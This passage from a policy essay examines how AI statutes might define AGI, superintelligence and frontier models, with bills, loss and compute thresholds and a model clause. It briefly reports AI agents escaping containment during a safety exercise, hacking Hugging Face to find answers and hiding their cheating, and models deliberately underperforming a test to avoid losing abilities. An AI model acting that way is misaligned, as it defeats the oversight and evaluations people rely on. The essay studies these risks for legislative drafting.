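In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. This solved the conflict of interest, but the companies announced no test for the panel to apply, so its members would have had to choose among definitions like those above.

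OpenAI and Microsoft amended their contract again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which are subject to a cap, now run until 2030, and Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032. Neither date depends on OpenAI's technological progress, including whether it achieves AGI. The companies could replace a disputed concept with dates because they were dividing money, but a legislature worried about what a system might do cannot do the same.

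### Two federal bills

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced systems to a government testing program. According to Congress Docket, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Congress Docket also reports that the energy secretary could propose a different definition under the bill, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, deploying a system without complying would cost at least $1 million a day.

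The bill also defines superintelligence, but as a subject for officials to study, and it does not ban building it. According to the text on Congress.wiki, officials must assess whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and prepare options, including nationalization, in case it seems likely to arrive. Vague wording in this definition does little harm because the fine depends on the compute threshold.

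Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Whether someone faces prison under the act depends on its definition of artificial superintelligence. The sponsors changed the wording of that definition between their announcement and the bill.

| Text | What superintelligence means | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | AI that can operate alone for long periods, perform at a superhuman level and modify itself in ways that could escape human control | Officials study it and plan for it |
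| Sanders-Casar summary, September 3, 2026 | AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Ban |
| Sanders-Casar bill, September 23, 2026 | AI that exceeds people in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | Ban |

The wording in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would have banned AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, since it included systems that only matched people. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill itself as covering only systems that outperform humans. This definition fits the word "superintelligence" better, but it doesn't specify whether a system must outperform an average adult or the best specialist in each field. Astra might already outperform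 an average adult in most academic subjects.

The cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus, who has long called for a federal AI agency, wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that a temporary pause might be necessary but a permanent, unilateral ban went too far.

### Does the ban cover existing models?

A second part of the 2026 bill matters more for systems already in use. It bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six such traits and that one is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that had it, even inside a company. The listed traits include the capacity to:

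- "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw leading companies' current models. Its best evidence is a press release in which the sponsors described current models as able to hack into computers and automate research.

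The text supports the critics. The research trait covers systems that can "greatly accelerate" research as well as those that automate the whole process. No released model automates the whole process, but there is good evidence that some already greatly accelerate it. Examples of deception are even easier to find. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. A court might exempt some systems by requiring proof that a listed trait could lead to superintelligence, but "could" is a low standard. The ban on possession might also apply to someone who keeps a capable open model on a home computer.

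Casar responded that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He is right about the pause, which covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department has staff and rules. But his response doesn't address the objection to the precursor ban, a separate rule. The sponsors may want to cover today's models, since they cited those models' abilities as a reason to act. If so, the bill should name the abilities it bans and say how strong each must be, because violations can carry up to 20 years in prison and, according to Reason, recklessness is enough for criminal liability.

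Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the September bill, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. British lawmakers have also proposed a ban, as Perrigo (2026) noted in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

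### Testing for a capability

Anyone enforcing a capability threshold needs a test, and AI tests quickly become outdated. Once the leading models all score near the maximum on a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them, and a law that named it would treat them all alike.

A high score can also hide unreliable performance. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when the researchers counted a question as correct only if the model got it right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions. Small error rates add up in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54 percent of the time.

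Which figure a law should use depends on the law's purpose. If the aim is to prevent an attack, regulators should look at a model's best performance, because someone who wants a weapon design can try many times and needs only one success. If the law concerns whether a system can replace human workers, the system's consistency matters more. The phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance" could refer to either best performance or consistency. A statute that uses it would also need a rule for measurement error, as in the IQ cases.

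A model can deliberately score below its ability on a test, as a person can on an IQ test. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., Apollo Research, 2024) reports that several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, deliberately gave wrong answers on an arithmetic test when accompanying documents indicated that a high score would lead developers to remove some of the models' abilities. A legal capability threshold would create the same situation, since a model that scored too high might not be released. Its developer would have a similar incentive to test it less thoroughly.

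### Pretraining loss as a limit

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that does not depend on exam questions. After pretraining, researchers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −log(p)

A model that predicts better has a lower loss. Researchers often express loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

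Pachocki wanted developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor their models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who thought loss was a much better basis for such limits than compute, because it reflects improvements in training efficiency. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

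Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica (2026) observed in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarizes three drawbacks Kaplan identified to using loss as a limit. First, loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it learns to solve problems and act as an assistant. The figures oaoage gives for OpenAI's models show how large those gains can be.

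| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Like the export controls' MTOPS score, loss can misrank systems, and changing the limit would not fix the ranking.

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can change the number by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) gave the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so have a high loss. They still thought a limit on loss would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. The numbers are also hard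 to compare between companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code.

The third drawback is that a limit would push developers toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned that laws built around pretraining could miss progress made by other methods. Kaplan proposed tracking several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This proposal is sensible but would be hard to write into a statute, because someone would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

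### Anthropic decides it has met its own threshold

Anthropic had already tried to define the last of those measures. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that automates research, which the company can meet in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice their earlier pace, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase and that continuing the trend seems likely to speed up progress further.

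On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the finding rested on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A document dated the day before stated that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress.

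The threshold is hard to apply even to past progress, although it looks numerical. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration but considered that figure very uncertain.

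Experts have disagreed about whether Anthropic crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company had done so by July, though most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking it had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the published report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

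Anthropic also holds most of the evidence. Its public report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two, but the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, so outsiders cannot check the prediction behind the November finding.

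It makes sense to let a threshold depend on expectations, because benchmark scores show that progress has accelerated only after the research that produced it is over. A company can reasonably take precautions based on a forecast, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the forecast was right.

If the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act were in force, Anthropic's statement that AI was helping to double its pace of progress would be strong evidence that the company had a system able to "greatly accelerate" research. The next company to approach that threshold would then have a reason not to investigate, or at least not to write down what it found.

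## Which drafting methods suit AI statutes

A company that fears its new model will cross a capability threshold can decline to test it. The older cases may be a poor guide to AI because they concerned subjects, such as owls and comatose patients, that could not refuse testing.

### How far the older cases apply

AI changes faster than anything in those cases. Biologists took about fifty years to reclassify the snail darter. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index of model capabilities has risen about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before. Even the export controls on computers had to keep up with slower change. Their thresholds doubled about every 13 months, but if training becomes six times more efficient each year, a given amount of compute becomes twice as effective in less than five months.

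But rapid scientific change caused few of the older failures. The model statute on death was stricter than the doctors' tests from the start, and courts narrowed the definition of disability without any new science. Rapid change also affects some parts of a law more than others. An engineered epidemic will be as harmful in 2030 as in 2026, so a statute can keep its purpose while the numbers in it change every year.

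AI developers also hold most of the evidence and, like the makers of delta-8 THC and export-grade chips, can redesign a product to stay under a threshold. This makes drug law and export controls better precedents than species law. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public cannot see inside AI labs and promises outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Anthropic can withdraw that promise because it is voluntary, but a statute can make access a legal requirement. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, which is a good reason to start with disclosure.

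The third difference is that AI has no settled profession that a legislature could defer to. Evaluators have no license and no agreed set of tests, and they move easily between developers and their critics. By the time Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published their report in November 2026, one of its writers had joined Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

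One way to create the missing institution is to set up a self-regulatory organization. A proposal in Lawfare describes one whose rules would bind every frontier developer, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The Cato Institute cites the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers, as an example of regulation that uses industry expertise and keeps pace with the industry. But that body oversees thousands of firms, while only a handful of companies lead AI development, so one or two members could dominate a similar body for AI.

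Some testing methods already exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. Testers measure how much access to the model raises the novices' success rate. Experts can run that test, but deciding how large an increase the law should allow is a value judgment.

### Avoiding the term "AI"

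Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) argues that legislators should not use the term "AI" to set a law's scope. He says a legal definition should be neither too broad nor too narrow, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. He thinks existing definitions of AI clearly meet only the last requirement, because the term covers everything from game-playing programs to driverless cars. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* later reviewed a hundred official definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used one that would include a cheap calculator.

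Schuett would start from the risk and define its cause, which could be how developers make a system, what people use it for, or what it can do. A law could combine these elements. His example covers facial recognition systems that use supervised learning (training on labeled examples) for law enforcement.

Each added element excludes some harmless systems, but it also gives developers another way to avoid the definition. A company could fall outside Schuett's example definition by training its system on unlabeled photographs, much as cloning fell outside a definition based on fertilisation. His list of requirements doesn't include a test for evasion, so a definition can meet them all and still have this weakness.

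Defining uses is also harder than Schuett suggests. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs, among other things. As worded, the bill might have required both from a business that advertised a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement.

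Schuett doubts that anyone could define the generality of a system's intelligence precisely enough for a statute. He suggests instead defining abilities that could lead to artificial general intelligence, such as recursive self-improvement, which he describes as an agent's ability to "iteratively improve its own performance". That description arguably also covers a spam filter that retrains itself on its users' corrections.

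### Regulating conduct

Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley, two American legal scholars whom Schuett quotes, doubt that legislators need to define "robot." "What we actually need are rules that regulate unsafe driving behavior," they wrote in 2019. Their argument assumes that the harm lies in what a machine does, so a court can judge it without classifying the machine. This is persuasive for cars because crashes are frequent, visible, and usually small enough that courts and legislators can learn from each one.

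The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, where the first case may be the one the law was meant to prevent. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model may acquire a tendency to deceive during training, before anyone uses it, and that users have little ability to detect it. Legislators could regulate the developer's conduct instead, for example by banning training without adequate safeguards. But they would still have to define the bad conduct and specify which developers and training runs the law covers. California's narrow definition of a reportable incident shows that definitions of conduct can fail too.

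### Regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make a law's application depend on the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A Michigan bill takes a similar approach with lower figures, covering any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

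Ball and Ramakrishnan argue mainly that leading companies change more slowly than their models, so legislators would need to update a spending threshold less often. They add that some dangers do not come from any one model. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage safety systems, or hundreds of small models might work together. Under a company-based law, regulators also needn't decide when an updated model counts as a new one, because the company can report on all its work at regular intervals. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, which regulators often oversee as institutions, and contrast both with drug makers, whose products regulators approve one at a time.

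A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking, labor and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. Financial accounts are also easier to audit than compute records, because outsiders already check them for investors and tax authorities.

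They have less to say about a small company with a dangerous model. If such models spread widely, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". Their sample clause also brings the disputed concept of AGI back into the definition, because it counts spending only if the developer foreseeably aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company that spends $2 billion on research could argue that its products fall short of typical human reasoning.

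### A filter and a power to designate

A layered definition starts with a numerical test that is easy to apply, usually training compute, and lets an official add models that the test misses. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, notes that a high compute threshold has the further advantage of exempting small developers.

But compute is becoming harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether developers should count a training run that failed and restarted, and how they should treat a model that keeps learning after release. If all its later use counts as training, almost any popular model will eventually cross the threshold. Caputo notes that the years of ever larger pretraining runs were unusually convenient for regulators, who could track the supply of chips and energy and roughly predict what a run would produce.

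The second layer partly makes up for this, because an official can designate a model that the count misses. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) proposes relying more heavily on capabilities. It asks Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with companies, and update it regularly. Both approaches assume that the agency can find out what a model can do, even if its developer has filed nothing.

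### Four cases

Four hypothetical cases show where the approaches differ. In each, the law aims to prevent catastrophes. The compute threshold is 10^26 training operations, and the version with designation also lets an agency add or exempt models. The company test covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and the capability test covers systems that would substantially help somebody cause mass casualties.

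| Case | Should the law cover it? | Compute line | Line with designation | Company test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations by a large company | Yes | No | Yes, after designation | Yes | Yes, after testing |
| Weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes, until the agency exempts it | Only if a large AI developer made it | No |
| Small model distilled from a stronger one | Yes, if it kept the dangerous abilities | No | Yes, if the agency finds out about it | Only if its developer is large | Yes, after testing |
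| Agent system that gets its strength from computation at the time of use | Yes | No | Yes, if the agency can designate systems | Only if its developer is large | Depends on the test's computing budget |

A threshold based on compute alone misclassifies all four cases. The cases are deliberately hard, and every approach would cover a large company's dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations. But the first case is no longer unusual, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations.

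A statute can exclude weather models with a few more words. California's SB 53, for example, covers only general-purpose foundation models, so a weather model would probably fall outside it. Legislators have made the problem with distilled models worse. New York's frontier AI law originally covered them, but the Center for Data Innovation reports that amendments in March 2026 removed them and adopted California's language.

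The company test covers all three dangerous systems if the developer is large, but it also covers a harmless weather model from the same company. The test misses the small model if a start-up distills it, and the agent system if a start-up builds it from other companies' models.

Even a capability test is difficult to apply to agent systems. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that agents score higher and solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computation. Suppose an agent breaks into a protected network on 5 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40 percent for 10 attempts and 92 percent for 50. A tester who pays for one attempt would probably underestimate what a criminal could do by paying for 50. A capability threshold therefore has to specify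 a computing budget, and the budget should rise as computation gets cheaper.

### Scoring the methods

For a statute that places safety duties on AI developers, the table shows how the seven drafting methods and the layered definition rate on the six tests. The ratings are judgments based on the earlier cases and the four above.

| Method | Fit to purpose | Notice | Ease of checking | Ability to change | Legitimacy | Resistance to evasion |
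|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed criterion, such as "exceeds humans in most tasks" | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Open term left to courts | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Deference to a profession | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Delegation to an agency | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |
| Incorporation of an outside standard, with its revisions | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Poor | Fair |
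| Numerical proxy in the statute | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor | Good | Poor |
| List of named models | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Numerical filter with designation | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Good |

An open term such as "unreasonably dangerous" can cover any new technique, but a court could apply it only after somebody sued, and perhaps only after a disaster. A statutory list gives clear notice, but a developer can escape it by releasing the next version under a new name. An agency that publishes its designations can give the same notice and extend the list faster than a legislature could, as with temporary drug orders.

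No method rates well on both notice and resistance to evasion, because a developer that knows exactly where the line is can work out how to stay below it. How much notice a statute should give up depends on the penalty for misjudging which side of the line one is on.

### Matching the definition to the duty

A little arithmetic shows why. Let p be the chance that a model near the line is dangerous, A the cost of wrongly covering a harmless model, and B the harm that the duty would have prevented if the law wrongly leaves out a dangerous one. Covering the model does more good than harm when

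p > A / (A + B)

Suppose a report costs a developer $100,000 and would prevent $10 million of harm, on average, if the model is dangerous. The law should then require a report when p, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds about 1 percent. If a ban would prevent $3 billion of harm when the model is dangerous but cost $1 billion when it isn't, p must exceed 25 percent to justify the ban. Even 25 percent is too low for a prison sentence, because the constitutional requirement of fair notice and the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt both rule out punishing people on a one-in-four chance.

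A reporting duty can therefore use a low compute threshold that covers many harmless models. The threshold can't be too low, because companies must pay for each report and someone in government must read it. The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" and cites a projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. That many short notices would be manageable, though full safety audits of that many models might overwhelm a small agency.

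A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 separates the duties in this way. It classifies models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. But according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block such a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

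Critics attacked the bill from both sides, mostly over different definitions. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that it arguably made it harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. Sacks's complaint is about the compute threshold, and how serious it is depends on how much the bill demands of a start-up that crosses that threshold. Hashim's is about the power to block a release. The word "imminent" makes that power hard to use against a model that might take a terrorist months to exploit.

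### A model clause

The following clause for a federal statute combines a compute filter, a company test and a designation power. Its harm figures come from Anthropic's draft, and its description of general-purpose models comes from the EU AI Act.

> 1. Purpose. This Act aims to warn the government about AI systems that could cause, or substantially help someone cause, death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, and to reduce that risk.
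>
> 2. Filter. A developer must notify the agency within 14 days if it (a) plans to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, including later training and the generation of training data, or (b) spent more than $1 billion, together with its affiliates, on developing such models in the previous calendar year. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.
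>
> 3. Designation. The agency may designate any AI model or system, regardless of its training compute or developer, if evidence shows that it could contribute to the harm in section 1 when run on a budget a user could realistically afford. The agency must give the developer written reasons. The safety duties in Part B apply only to designated models and systems.
>
> 4. Appeal. The developer may appeal within 30 days to a panel of three experts who have no financial interest in any AI developer, and then to a federal court. The safety duties begin 60 days after designation unless the panel overturns it. Nobody commits an offense under Part B before receiving written notice of the designation.
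>
> 5. Duty to decide. By March 1 each year, the agency must decide whether to raise, lower, keep or replace each measure in section 2. Before deciding, it must compare the dangerous abilities of models just above and just below each measure. It must publish its reasons. Congress delegates the power to make these changes to the agency. If the agency misses the date, the compute figure halves until it decides, and anyone may sue to compel a decision.

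The delegation in section 5 is explicit because, since *Loper Bright*, an agency can no longer count on courts to defer to its reading of a vague term. The section 5 draft includes the power to replace a measure, and the required comparison of models on either side of it, because American officials kept raising the MTOPS threshold for years after the metric had stopped working. Halving the figure gives developers a reason to press the agency for a decision. It errs toward covering too much, but the only duty affected is sending a notice.

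### Objections to the clause

The wording that excludes the weather model also excludes specialized models that may be more dangerous than any chatbot. A company could use 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model on genetic data alone to design viruses, and it would not have to notify anyone, because the model would perform only one kind of task. The agency could designate the model, but would first have to learn that it existed. Adding biological models to the filter by name would close this gap, but the filter would still miss other dangerous specialized models that it didn't name.

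Both parts of the filter would also miss a start-up that distills a powerful model and uses it privately. If the start-up released the model for anyone to download, outsiders could test it and alert the agency, but by then nobody could recall the copies. A duty on cloud companies to assess what their largest customers intend to do, like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, would help a little, but distillation may not need enough computing power to trigger it.

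An administration could also abuse the power to designate by targeting the models of a company it dislikes and sparing a competitor's. Written reasons and an independent panel make that harder, but finding three experts with no financial interest in AI will be difficult, and a 60-day delay can be very costly for a company whose product may be obsolete within a year. Safety advocates, however, could fairly say that 60 days is too long to leave a dangerous system without safeguards.

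Section 3 also gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, a problem Ball and Ramakrishnan warn of in any law triggered by such abilities. The clause reduces this problem among large companies, which must notify the agency whatever their test results. But notification alone doesn't produce evidence, so the agency would need its own testers and a legal right to examine the models.

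Legislators may refuse to pass the clause. California legislators removed a much smaller delegation from SB 53, and the 2025 Senate bill on AI testing left Congress the final say over its definition. Some of that reluctance is principled, since the clause would let an unelected agency decide which companies must bear expensive duties. Congress could keep that decision by writing more detailed designation criteria, but it would then have to amend them whenever a new kind of system appeared.
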